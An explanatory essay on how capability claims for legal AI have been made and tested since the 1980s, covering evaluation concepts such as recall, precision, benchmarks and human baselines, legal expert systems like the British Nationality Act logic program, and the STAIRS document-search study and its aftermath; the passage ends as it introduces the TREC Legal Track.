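# Claims made for legal AI since the 1980s, how they were tested, and what they teach about capability announcements

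## What a claim about legal AI consists of, and how it is checked

Legal AI is software that does lawyers' work or helps with it. Lawyers search statutes and earlier court decisions for the law that governs a question. They review documents, sometimes millions of them, because in many lawsuits each side must hand over its relevant documents. They also predict how courts will rule, draft contracts and court filings, advise clients, and argue before judges. Since the 1980s, companies and researchers have announced software for each of these tasks. In later tests, the software has often done less than its developers claimed.

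A capability claim is a public statement that an AI system can do a named task to a named standard. It is an overclaim if it goes beyond the evidence its maker had or what later tests support. Recognizing an overclaim takes some knowledge of how the systems work and how people measure their performance.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest of these programs is the legal expert system, which applies hand-written rules of law to facts the user enters. For example, a rule might be that a notice is invalid if the tenant pays monthly and the landlord gave less than thirty days' notice. Anyone can read the rules and see how the program reached its answer. But someone has to write every rule, keep it current, and decide beforehand how to handle words like "reasonable".

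Early legal search systems found documents by matching words. Later ones learn from examples that a lawyer has marked as relevant or irrelevant, a method lawyers call technology-assisted review. Search results are measured by recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search finds, and precision, the share of the documents found that are relevant. If a collection holds 1,000 relevant letters, and a search returns 500 letters of which 400 are relevant, recall is 40% and precision is 80%. Anyone who reads the results can work out the precision, but estimating recall also requires checking a sample of the documents that the search did not return.

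Statistical predictors use patterns in past cases to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new one, such as an appeal succeeding or the police arresting a defendant again. They need past cases that resemble future ones, but no statement of the law. They may use only information that exists before the outcome.

A large language model is trained on a large amount of text to produce text in answer to a prompt, the user's typed request. On its own, it answers from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search first finds documents, and the model then receives them together with the question. The answer can still be wrong if the search finds the wrong case or the model misdescribes the case it receives.

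Such failures are commonly called hallucinations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as hallucinated if it contains incorrect information or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. That definition covers both a nonexistent case and a real case cited for something the court never held. Sellers have sometimes used the word more narrowly. An executive at one legal publisher appeared to apply it only to invented cases, statutes and regulations. By that definition, a tool could link every answer to a real but irrelevant judgment and still count as free of hallucinations.

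### The five parts of a claim

Suppose a company advertises a program as "95% accurate at contract review". To understand that number, a reader needs to know the task, the test material, the comparison group, the scoring rule and the conditions of use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) maps how researchers test AI systems and identifies much the same elements, but divides them more finely.

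The task named in a claim can cover different kinds of work. "Contract review" can mean sorting clauses by type, flagging clauses that depart from the client's usual terms, or judging whether the client should sign. A program that gets 95% on sorting may be useless at judging. Researchers usually compare systems with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some larger phenomenon. They may represent it poorly, since fewer than 10% of the 445 language-model benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue more generally that people present scores as direct measurements of ability, when a score is only evidence from which to infer it. On LegalBench,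 a widely used set of legal reasoning tasks, the best model scored 88.56% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. That figure covers jobs such as naming the type of a contract clause and doesn't measure the error rate in the briefs and memos that lawyers produce.

The test material matters just as much. A law firm that reviews scanned leases with handwritten amendments learns little if the company tested its program on short supply agreements in clean digital text. If those agreements were also in the model's training text, the program may have memorised the answers, a fault researchers call contamination. Test makers guard against it by keeping a held-out set of tasks private so that nobody can train a system on them. The number of test items also matters. With 100 clauses drawn at random, a score of 95 fits a true rate from about 89% to 98%, so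 a rival's 92 may be no worse. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The scoring rule can be the most misleading part of a claim. Suppose a test has 50 contracts with 20 clauses each, and 50 of the 1,000 clauses are harmful to the client. The program must flag the harmful clauses, and its "accuracy" is the share of all clauses it labels correctly. Three very different programs then score the same 95%.

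| Program | Clauses flagged | Harmful clauses found, of 50 | False alarms | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% | undefined |
| B | 80 | 40 | 40 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 100 | 50 | 50 | 95% | 100% | 50% |

Program A never flags anything, so it is right about the 950 harmless clauses but useless to the client. Program C finds every harmful clause but also flags 50 harmless ones, and most clients would gladly accept the extra reading. Accuracy is lower when counted by contract instead of by clause. If errors fall at random, a program that is right on 95% of clauses gets all 20 clauses of a contract right only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the twentieth power).

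Another part of a claim is the comparison group, the people or systems whose results a score is compared with. A score of 95% is poor if experienced lawyers reach 99% on the same clauses and impressive if they reach 85%. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out, readers who would expect a human baseline and find none cannot compare the claim with a professional standard. Bean and colleagues found a human baseline in 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed. Even where one exists, its meaning depends heavily on who the people were and how they worked. Law students working under time pressure are easier to outperform than specialists with a library. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that "human-level" depends on the benchmark and on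 the sample of humans, which is often small or chosen for convenience. For a person who cannot afford a lawyer, the relevant comparison may be with having no legal help.

A legal AI tool may be tested under different conditions from those in which it is used. In the test, the company's engineers may have written the prompts, and a lawyer may have corrected the output before it was scored. Such a test does not show how the tool performs for a paralegal who writes her own prompt and forwards the answer unread. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) note in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's output significantly, and that a model's behaviour can shift over time. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says that a seller's evidence of general capability leaves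 open whether the buyer's workflow preserves the test conditions. It also rejects any universal accuracy threshold. How much evidence a use requires depends on factors such as how serious an error would be and whether it could be undone. An error rate that is acceptable in a rough internal memo may be intolerable in a court brief.

### False, untested, narrow, or about the future

Critics tend to call every overclaim false, often wrongly. A claim is false when the facts contradict it. Suppose the invented company reports 95%, but repeating the same test under the same conditions gives 80%. If the test covers too many clauses for chance to explain the gap, the claim was false.

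A firm that makes an untested claim does not know whether it is true, and American advertising law treats that as a wrong in itself. In a 1984 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reaffirmed that a firm needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. A firm without one breaks the law even if later evidence supports the claim, although the FTC may then decide not to bring a case. If an advertisement says "tests prove", the firm must have those tests. If an advertisement names no particular level of support, what counts as a reasonable basis depends on several factors, including the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of finding out, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable.

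Claims that are true of a narrow test are more common and harder to dispute. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and the second is less certain because the test contains only a sample of that population. Neither measures performance on other kinds of work. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a developer claims the "fewest instances" of bias and hallucination in patient care after testing mostly on electronic records. The legal equivalent is a high score on the bar exam, the test that American law graduates take for their licence. Kapoor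 and colleagues object that answering bar exam questions is not a lawyer's job. The score can be genuine, but the claim based on it should be narrower.

A forecast concerns something that has not happened, so no test of today's product can settle it. It can be checked later if it names an outcome and a date, but "AI will replace junior lawyers" names no date. *Will AI transform law?* notes that people have thought for more than 60 years that predicting judges' decisions would soon be possible. A 2011 newspaper headline went further: "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues report, the number of lawyers in the United States had risen by 8%. This is strong evidence that software has not replaced the profession, though it may still have taken over some of the document review. Forecasts do the most damage when they are written in the present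 tense, as when a company says its product "can" do what it hopes the next version will do.

### Why legal work is hard to score, and why it is worth studying

Kapoor and colleagues classify legal tasks by whether a clear correct answer exists and whether the system has the information that decides it. Sorting requests for help by area of law largely meets both conditions, since lawyers can label the requests and compare answers. Drafting a court filing lacks a clear correct answer, because competent lawyers would choose different strategies. A system predicting a ruling lacks deciding information, because much of what influences a judge is not in the file. They conclude that the tasks that would change the profession most are also the hardest to evaluate, and so the most open to overoptimism. They wrote in early 2024, and models have improved a lot since, but better models do not remove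 the difficulty of measuring performance on these tasks.

Having one expert mark the answer is a weak check, because experts can grade the same answer very differently. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) recounts a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, a single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of .96. In a German trial, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 mock exams using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average, on an 18-point scale. A machine that "agrees with the expert" may therefore agree with one expert and not with another. Panels of graders give a much more consistent standard, but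 they cost many times as much.

Many legal errors also surface late or never. A badly drafted clause causes no trouble until the parties have a dispute, which may take ten years. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the tool missed. A reader can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but can find a missing decision only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save. A correct answer may also become wrong when the law changes.

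Document review mostly avoids these problems, and Williams treats it as the one area of legal AI with a robust body of evidence. The collection is fixed, people can label a sample of it at reasonable cost, and courts apply a standard that is itself a rate. Courts have accepted software for this work based on such measurements for more than a decade.

Claims about AI are easier to check in law than in most other trades because much legal work becomes public. Lawyers sign what they file, opponents have good reason to look for mistakes in it, and judges write down what they find. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association said that lawyers' professional duties include understanding a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verifying its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. In 2026, New York's courts adopted a policy that includes a similar model rule, which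 judges may impose. Researchers have also published tests of commercial legal products and general models, so outsiders can sometimes compare advertised claims with measured results.

The public record is also biased, however. Williams cites a database that had logged about 2,300 incidents of AI hallucination. It is best at recording errors that opponents and judges can check, especially citations to cases that do not exist, and it mostly omits missed authorities and poor advice. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right, so the count shows that failures are real and frequent but can't be used to calculate any tool's failure rate.

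## Legal expert systems of the 1980s and why few were used

Legal expert systems boomed in the 1980s. Their builders observed that much of the law already consists of written rules, which a programmer could translate for a computer. In the best-known attempt, a group around the computer scientist Robert Kowalski at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981, which defines who is a British citizen. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how they did it and the problems they met.

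### From a statute to an answer

Under section 1(1) of the Act, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is settled in the country. Slightly simplified, the rule in the program amounts to this:

```
X becomes a citizen under section 1(1) on date D
   if X was born in the UK
   and the date of X's birth is D
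   and D is 1 January 1983 or later
   and on D, a parent of X was a citizen or was settled in the UK
```

X and D stand for any person and any date. Sergot and colleagues wrote such rules in Prolog, a programming language in which a program is a list of facts and if-then rules. To test a conclusion, Prolog works backwards. It finds a rule that ends in that conclusion and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions, using other rules, stored facts or calculation. If none of these settles a condition, the program prompts the user for the answer.

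In the group's own example, the user wants to know whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program asks for Peter's date of birth (3 May 1983), checks that it falls after 1 January 1983, and asks whether he was born in the UK (yes). It then needs a parent who qualifies, so it asks for his father's name (William). William was born in 1952, too early for section 1(1), but another section covers people his age. Broadly, anyone who was a "citizen of the UK and Colonies" with the right to live in Britain just before the Act took effect became a British citizen that day. The user confirms that William met both conditions and that Peter has never renounced or lost his citizenship. The program concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). The user can type "why" at any question to see the rule behind it, and "how" at the end to see the derivation. Later language-model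 products do not offer this step-by-step check.

Other provisions were harder to translate. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false. That works well for exceptions, since it is reasonable to assume that an exception does not apply if nobody can show that it does. But when a baby's parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does and denies citizenship to a child the section was meant to protect. A full fix would have meant listing every way a parent can fail to qualify, and the Act has too many. Instead, the group had the program ask the user about the parents' status, but only when both parents are known.

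The program handles vague terms such as "good character" in the simplest way available. It assumes the condition is met and attaches it to the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character."

A student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the British Nationality Act's 73 pages in two months, without expert legal help. The full translation had about 500 rules, and the group ran about 150 of them on the small computers of the time. They tested the program on only a limited number of real and invented people, and wrote that they never meant to make it a fully working system. COHUBICOL, a European research project on law and computing, classes it as a proof of concept in *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022) and notes that a user's reading of a vague term may differ from a court's.

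The group's main claim, that a computer can apply a statute of this kind mechanically to individual cases, was therefore modest, and their example supports it. Their experience fits poorly with another of their claims, that knowledge in this form is easy to modify. They reported that once they had hundreds of rules, even a minor change "was not always easy", and that whether it forced a major restructuring was largely a matter of luck.

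### A product for lawyers

The Latent Damage System, which Phillip Capper and Richard Susskind published in 1988, was a finished product with a narrow purpose, which was to work out the deadline for suing over latent damage. The deadline is hard to work out because nobody can see such damage at first, as with a house built on bad foundations. Parliament changed the rules in 1986 and again in 1987. A reviewer of the handbook *Richards Butler on Latent Damage* complained that one set of facts could now produce nine different time limits.

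Capper was an authority on latent damage law and had written the first book on the 1986 statute. Susskind had studied expert systems from the standpoint of legal philosophy. Their publisher, Butterworths, sold the system on two floppy disks, with a book, for £64.50. Its advertisement, *Latent Damage Law*, claimed that expert systems in general could reason with the "informal and judgmental knowledge inherent in expert legal reasoning" and were therefore set to become a vital part of legal practice.

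*Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* (Bench-Capon, 1989) describes the Latent Damage System more soberly. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at Liverpool, had worked on the Imperial College approach and favoured it. He writes that the system leads a lawyer who already knows the law of negligence through the relevant questions and shows what follows from each answer. The lawyer "must do all the specifically legal reasoning himself".

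Even so, the system could be useful. Susskind estimated that a competent lawyer would need five to ten hours to understand the 1986 Act, but could solve a problem with the system in five to ten minutes. This co-author's estimate compares learning a whole statute with answering one question, so a lawyer with several such cases would save less time per case. Bench-Capon adds that the system's output sometimes surprised Capper, who decided on reflection that it was right. This suggests that the program applied Capper's rules more reliably than Capper did, but it doesn't show that a court would have agreed with those rules.

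### What the builders promised

The hopes for expert systems in general were much larger. Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, quotes a 1984 text in which R. Davis called building them "a form of intellectual cloning". Once builders had questioned an expert and put the answers into a program, the expertise would become "easily replicated, readily distributed, and essentially immortal". Leith writes that in law this meant cheap, good advice for everyone and less need for expensive experts. Research funders often told him that a few days away with a group of experts would be enough to extract the rules. Britain's Alvey programme spent £200 million of public money on computing research, a small part of it on legal expert systems.

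Philip Leith, of Queen's University Belfast, says researchers described many legal systems that never became available for public testing. CASE, a system meant to help magistrates choose sentences, never got past the demonstration stage. Its designer believed it would improve the quality of their decisions. Leith thinks the designer misjudged what magistrates wanted, since they were confident in their own judgment and the technical law was not the hard part of their work.

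Legal researchers were encouraged by expert systems in other fields, reasoning that what worked in medicine should work in the "easier" field of law. Leith shows that some of those successes were doubtful too. Mycin, a program for choosing antibiotics, did well in the laboratory but was not used on hospital wards. The team behind Dendral, a chemistry program, wrote that users did not always report the problems they solved with it, and took this as "one sign of a successful application". When a book review referred to a hundred-million-dollar success for Prospector, a mineral exploration program, its developers wrote to the journal that the statement had no factual basis.

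Leith took part in this dispute himself. He began a doctorate on the subject in about 1981 and soon became sceptical. He had to expand his dissertation because an examiner thought he had dismissed logic programming, the method behind Prolog, too lightly. He published the extra material in 1986 as an attack on Kowalski's school, and he concedes that its tone may not have been measured enough.

Susskind, one of the leading builders, nevertheless agreed with Leith that working systems were scarce. In *Artificial intelligence and legal reasoning*, a review of a 1987 book, he counted around 30 sustained research projects in the decade since 1977, but wrote that commercially viable expert systems in law remained "exceptionally thin on the ground". Susskind had good reason to say the opposite, so his remark is better evidence than Leith's.

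Leith also cites Kowalski's admission in a 2001 newsletter that he and his colleagues had "failed to live up to some of our most ambitious promises". They had hoped that logic programming would become the foundation of all computing, but they had not persuaded programmers to give up conventional languages for it. Kowalski (2001), in *Is Logic Really Dead or Only Just Sleeping?*, also recalled that logic had seemed to be dying and taking logic programming with it. The overclaim he admitted was about computing in general. Logic programming could fail to replace conventional languages and still be good enough to work out who is a British citizen. Kowalski has continued to work on coding legal rules, and in 2023 he and a colleague published a demonstration using a standard loan agreement.

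### Why the rules ran out

Many statutes contain words whose application people can dispute, a feature that legal philosophers call open texture. Bench-Capon gives an example from British social security law, under which a late claim for a benefit fails unless the claimant had "good cause" for the delay. Decided cases establish that being ill and confined to the house is good cause, unless the claimant lives with someone who could reasonably be expected to send in the claim. Suppose the cases also show that a child of 12 could be expected to post it and a child of three could not. A programmer can turn all of this into rules, but the rules won't settle the case of a claimant who lives with a six-year-old. A sensible answer may depend on facts the statute doesn't cover, such as how far away the postbox is.

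Legislators often choose such words on purpose. In *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, Bench-Capon (1994) recalls from his time at the Department of Health and Social Security that officials deliberately left adjudicators room to reach a just decision. One benefit went to married women who could do neither paid work nor "a substantial amount" of their normal household duties. Adjudicators applied that phrase so unevenly that a tribunal had to settle its meaning. The tribunal's reading was more generous than the government had intended, and the legislation was then amended. Anyone maintaining a program for this benefit would have had to revise it after the ruling and again after the amendment.

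*Legal Expert Systems* (Popple, 1990) gives two reasons why the obvious remedy, turning the court decisions into further rules, fails. First, the new rules will probably also contain disputable words. Second, a lawyer preparing for court needs more than a well-supported answer. The lawyer has to argue that the present case does not differ in any important way from earlier decisions that help the client, and that it does differ from those that hurt. A rule that condenses twenty decisions into one line leaves out the details needed for that argument.

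Popple preferred the approach of FINDER, an Australian program that dealt with disputes over who owns found property. It compared the user's case with decided ones and reported the most similar case, the most similar case with the opposite outcome, and how each differed from the user's. Popple proposed a system that would apply rules until it reached a disputed term and then switch to comparing cases. The system was still a research plan, although he noted that researchers had tried the two methods separately.

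Anne Gardner's 1987 book, which Susskind reviewed, dealt with the related problem of how a program can identify questions that are too hard for it. Her program, which covered the formation of contracts, separated easy questions from hard ones and answered only the easy ones. She planned a further level for questions on which lawyers could reasonably disagree, but did not build it. Users had to enter the facts in a formal notation close to a programming language, which Susskind thought was unrealistic.

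Some of what lawyers know is not written down. Sergot and colleagues argued that statutes almost eliminate the problem of extracting knowledge from experts, because the law is already on paper. That is true of the statute itself, but lawyers also use a great deal of other knowledge. In Leith and John Morison's interviews, barristers valued knowing how to move a case along more than knowing the law. One said that success in almost every case depended on the judge. Richard Ennals, reviewing a book by Susskind in *Expert systems in law*, observed that a field always looks easier to turn into rules from the outside, and that experts find they cannot fully express what they know as rules. Ennals had worked under Kowalski and thought Leith had misunderstood the aims of the work, but he agreed that the people building the systems knew too little law.

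Extracting the knowledge was also slow. Burkhard Schafer, a professor at Edinburgh, recalled in a talk reported in Legal IT Insider's *AI* that by the time researchers had finished, the technology or the client's business had often moved on. When Parliament then passed a new rule, the academics who had built the system were busy with something else, and the organisation that owned it often had nobody who could work in its programming language. The Imperial College group had trouble with minor changes even though their program followed the statute closely. This suggests that Bench-Capon was optimistic in expecting that, if a program followed the statute closely enough, someone could simply delete a repealed section and put in its replacement.

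Even a correct derivation falls short of legal advice. Peter's citizenship follows from what the user typed about William, and the program cannot check whether William's papers are genuine. A lawyer has to establish the facts, persuade someone of them and deal with an opponent who has a different version. Leith imagines two lawyers in court, each waving a printout that supports their side. He adds that the early hope of selling advice directly to the public faded quickly, partly because sellers feared liability for mistakes. That left professionals as the main market, and many saw no need for the help.

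### The replies, and a system that worked

The builders' best reply is that critics attacked claims the builders had not made. Sergot and colleagues said plainly that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning. Susskind argued that a simple question-and-answer program can solve cases that are easy for a specialist but "usually hopelessly difficult for non-experts", including lawyers from other fields.

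Bench-Capon made a similar case in 1994 against Robert Moles, a legal theorist who held that law does not consist of rules. He replied that in a well-designed system the rules only identify the issues, and a person decides each one. An official using the program makes those decisions, while a claimant's adviser has to predict what the official will decide. In his view, Moles's objections apply only to naive systems used naively, although he allowed that they might be fair criticism of the British Nationality Act program. His defence is persuasive, but a system that requires so much skill from its user is not a cheap replacement for a lawyer.

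Sergot answered Leith in a 2002 portrait of Kowalski. Leith says that Sergot rejected nearly all of his criticisms, and complains that Sergot left out what happened to logic programming afterwards. *The Scientific Contribution of Marek Sergot* (2012), a tribute by Barker, Jones, Kowalski and other colleagues, calls the British Nationality Act paper "hugely influential". It says that Sergot's work inspired some successful systems, citing an article on Australian public administration, but gives no figures for how much people used those systems.

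Leith suggests that no legal expert system succeeded, and that anyone who examines a supposedly working one will find it unused, overpromoted and "not much different from a list of boxes to tick". The strongest evidence against him is a pension program that Bench-Capon described in 1989. Clerks at the British social security department told people by letter whether they could expect a state retirement pension, and how much. The answer depended on a person's record of work and contributions, marriages, children and time abroad, and a married woman could sometimes use her husband's record instead of her own. Working by hand, the clerks were slow and made mistakes, often because they overlooked rules that seldom applied. The department built the Retirement Pension Forecast and Advice system to help them. With more than 300,000 cases a year, the department recovered the development cost in less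 than a year and expected to save about £1.7 million annually.

So at least one system was in regular use on a large scale. Bench-Capon was not neutral either, since he had worked for the department. His figures cover volume and cost but not how many forecasts were right, although accuracy was one of the main things the department wanted to improve. But the department recovered its costs within a year, which shows that people used the system, so Leith's claim is wrong on that point.

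Leith's argument about the boxes to tick is stronger. Bench-Capon himself says that the pension system required no judgment and that programmers could have built it in a conventional language. The department chose expert-system software because it was quicker to build with and seemed easier to maintain. If an expert system has to exercise something like a lawyer's judgment, the pension system was not one, and Leith can still say that none succeeded. But that definition also excludes much of what the builders defended as useful.

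Bench-Capon thought the same approach would suit many routine decisions about benefits, tax and employment, which officials without legal training make in large numbers. The pension system's difficult cases were those of people who had worked abroad, so clerks could spot them at once and handle them by hand. Other fields might lack this advantage, and Bench-Capon warned that users need some expertise to notice hard cases when they are less easy to recognise.

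## Document search: what lawyers thought they had found and what they had

While researchers were trying to turn legal rules into programs, companies were selling lawyers software for the simpler job of finding documents. IBM's STAIRS (Storage and Information Retrieval System) could search a large collection for any word or combination of words. According to *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996), IBM claimed that its internal studies showed recall (the share of relevant documents found) of 80% to 90%. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) measured recall of about 20%, although the lawyers in the test believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

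### The STAIRS test

The documents came from a lawsuit over BART, the San Francisco area's automated railway. *Text retrieval* (Bauman, 1994) recounts that a BART train had run through the last station on the line and into the parking lot. Bechtel, one of the defendants, used STAIRS to manage just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. David Blair, who was working for Bechtel as a document retrieval specialist, and M. E. Maron, of the University of California, Berkeley, ran the test just after the case settled.

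Bechtel's two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned these into searches and sent the lawyers copies of what they found. The lawyers graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said beforehand that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found that share.

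The lawyers' grades gave the precision, but for recall Blair and Maron also had to estimate how many relevant documents the searches had missed. A random sample of the whole collection was no use, because a typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents among the 40,000. They tried it as a check and found none. Instead they sampled the places where missed documents were most likely to be:

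1. They started from a search that had satisfied the lawyer. Suppose it returned only documents containing all of the words "train", "accident", "brakes" and "Fremont".
2. They formed groups of documents that contained some of these words but not others, such as the first three without "Fremont". Four words give 14 such groups, which do not overlap. Synonyms could widen the groups.
3. They drew random samples from the groups and sent them to the lawyer who had made the request. The lawyer graded them without knowing that they were not ordinary search results.
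4. They multiplied the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its group to estimate how many the search had missed.

Suppose a search found 30 relevant documents. In one group of 600 documents it did not retrieve, 10 of the 100 sampled are relevant, which suggests the search missed about 60 there. In a second group of 300, 10 of the 50 sampled are relevant, which suggests another 60. The search then found 30 of about 150 relevant documents, a recall of 20%. True recall is probably lower, since documents outside the sampled groups may also be relevant.

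Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average recall was 20%. Average precision was 79%, or 75.5% if larger searches count for more. Only one of the 40 searches reached the 75% recall that the lawyers required. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, adds that the lawyers had wanted every vital document and got 48% of them on average. That average leaves out 13 requests for which nobody found any vital documents.

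When Blair sent the lawyers the same documents again weeks later, they never changed a grade from relevant to irrelevant or back, so their grading did not explain the low recall. The paralegals were not clearly at fault either. On five requests that the lawyers repeated at the terminal themselves, the lawyers' average recall was 15%, against 11% for the paralegals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

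### Why the searches missed so much

The searchers had to guess which words the documents contained. People who were angry about the accident called it an accident, while those who might be blamed wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting about it began with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. In another search, for "trap correction", Blair and Maron found that the same thing was also called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They gave up after 40 hours and had no reason to think they had found every name for it.

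Common words caused the opposite problem. Some returned more than 10,000 documents, so the searchers added further required words to shorten the list, and each addition also removed relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate this with invented probabilities. Suppose the searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a certain word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. For a second word, the chances are 50% and 60%. A search that requires both words will find a given relevant document about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6). The example shows why adding words lowers recall, but it does not predict the 20%, because it treats the words as independent and covers a single search, whereas the lawyers combined the results of many.

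The "full text" was also incomplete. Blair mentions that Bechtel had usually entered only selected parts of each document, a little over 100,000 pages in all. Some of the documents that the searches missed may have contained the search terms in parts that nobody had typed in.

### Why nobody noticed

The lawyers had worked on the case from the start and had spent a year with the paralegals choosing the documents for the collection, but they still could not tell how many relevant documents their searches had missed. Suppose a search returns 253 documents, of which 200 are relevant. Precision is 79%, as in the test. Recall is 200 divided by the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, which the lawyer doesn't know.

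| | If the collection holds 250 relevant documents | If it holds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the lawyer reads | 253 | 253 |
| Relevant documents among them | 200 | 200 |
| Precision | 79% | 79% |
| Relevant documents missed | 50 | 800 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |

The lawyer reads the same 253 documents in both cases. Four out of five are relevant, but she can't tell from them whether she has missed 50 other relevant documents or 800. The real requests were smaller. For a request with 150 relevant documents, a lawyer would have read about 38 documents, found 30 of the relevant ones and missed 120.

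Blair checked whether the lawyers had simply mistaken precision for recall, and it seems they had not. They sometimes asked for more searching when well over 75% of the first results were relevant, and they accepted other searches after precision had fallen sharply. In his 1996 review, Blair prefers to explain their confidence by the "fallacy of abundance", which the information scientist Don Swanson described in 1960. In a large collection, almost any sensible search finds something useful, so the searcher concludes that little remains hidden. Bechtel's lawyers sometimes remembered more documents than they had found, but they searched a little longer and always finished believing they had the 75% of relevant documents they required.

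User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of recall. Users judge only what they receive, so they can be just as content with an AI-drafted memo that leaves out an important issue. IBM had good reason to think its customers were happy. It brought prospective buyers to see Bechtel's system, and the same lawyers and paralegals demonstrated it. Blair also says the other side settled partly because Bechtel had convinced it that Bechtel had better control of the documents, so STAIRS could help win a settlement without finding most of the evidence.

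### Salton's objections

Blair and Maron argued from their STAIRS results that full-text search was unlikely to work well on any large collection, and that having people assign subject terms to each document could be cheaper. They had discounted the optimistic results of Gerard Salton, a computer scientist at Cornell, because his collections were small. Salton (1986) replied in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, accepting their figures but objecting that they had not tested human indexing or compared large collections with small ones.

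Salton also argued that 20% recall with 75% precision was normal, and even good. His main evidence was Medlars, a medical database of more than 700,000 documents to which experts had assigned subject terms by hand. When its users searched narrowly, they got 19% recall and 80% precision, almost the same as with STAIRS. When they searched broadly, recall rose to 89% and precision fell to 20%, and they had to look through 500 to 600 documents. Salton took this to show that users could get high recall if they were willing to read that many documents. In a NASA test on 44,000 titles and abstracts, searching the text itself gave 78% recall, while searching terms assigned by experts gave 56%.

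Blair had questioned such comparisons earlier in 1986, arguing that the evaluators of Medlars and other systems had used biased methods to estimate what their searches missed. His later review explains that an evaluator who looks carelessly for missed documents finds few of them and so reports recall that is too high. If the true recall of Medlars was lower than reported, its users could not count on reaching 89% by reading more. That would weaken part of Salton's case but support his point that human indexing did no better than STAIRS.

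Blair and Maron published a point-by-point answer in 1990. In *STAIRS Redux*, Blair conceded that they had never measured a manually indexed system, though he doubted that one would have done much worse. He also explained that their harsh verdict was partly about cost. Bechtel had paid $26 to type in and check each document, over $1 million in total. By 1996 most documents were already in electronic form, and he was more convinced by the argument that full-text search was better than nothing.

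He stood by the 20% figure and called it a best case, because the searchers were skilled and had chosen the documents themselves. A study by Daniel Dabney had found similarly poor results in searches of court decisions, where one might expect more predictable vocabulary. But Bauman had reported two years earlier that other problems in how Bechtel managed its documents would have hurt any search method, and that lawyers were wrong to treat 20% as a built-in limit.

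Salton was right that the test could not show human indexing to be better. He accepted that the lawyers needed higher recall, and his remedy was to search more broadly and read more. But the lawyers thought they already had the 75% recall they needed, so they would have seen no reason to do that.

### Software that learns from the lawyer's choices

Bechtel's lawyers could not predict the words in a relevant document, but they could reliably recognise one when they saw it. Technology-assisted review uses this ability. A lawyer marks some documents, and the software learns from them and ranks the rest. The lawyer then marks more and the software adjusts its ranking, until few new relevant documents turn up. If people call an accident a "difficulty", the software can learn that from marked examples without anyone having to think of the word.

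Sellers of this software also made large claims, but by then they could be tested publicly. From 2006 to 2011, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests organised by the US standards institute NIST, included a Legal Track. Companies and universities searched the same documents for the same mock lawsuits, and the organisers estimated recall by sampling. The early tests used about seven million documents from litigation against tobacco companies. In 2007, keyword searches like those opposing lawyers negotiate found on average only about 22% of the relevant documents, close to the STAIRS result more than 20 years before.

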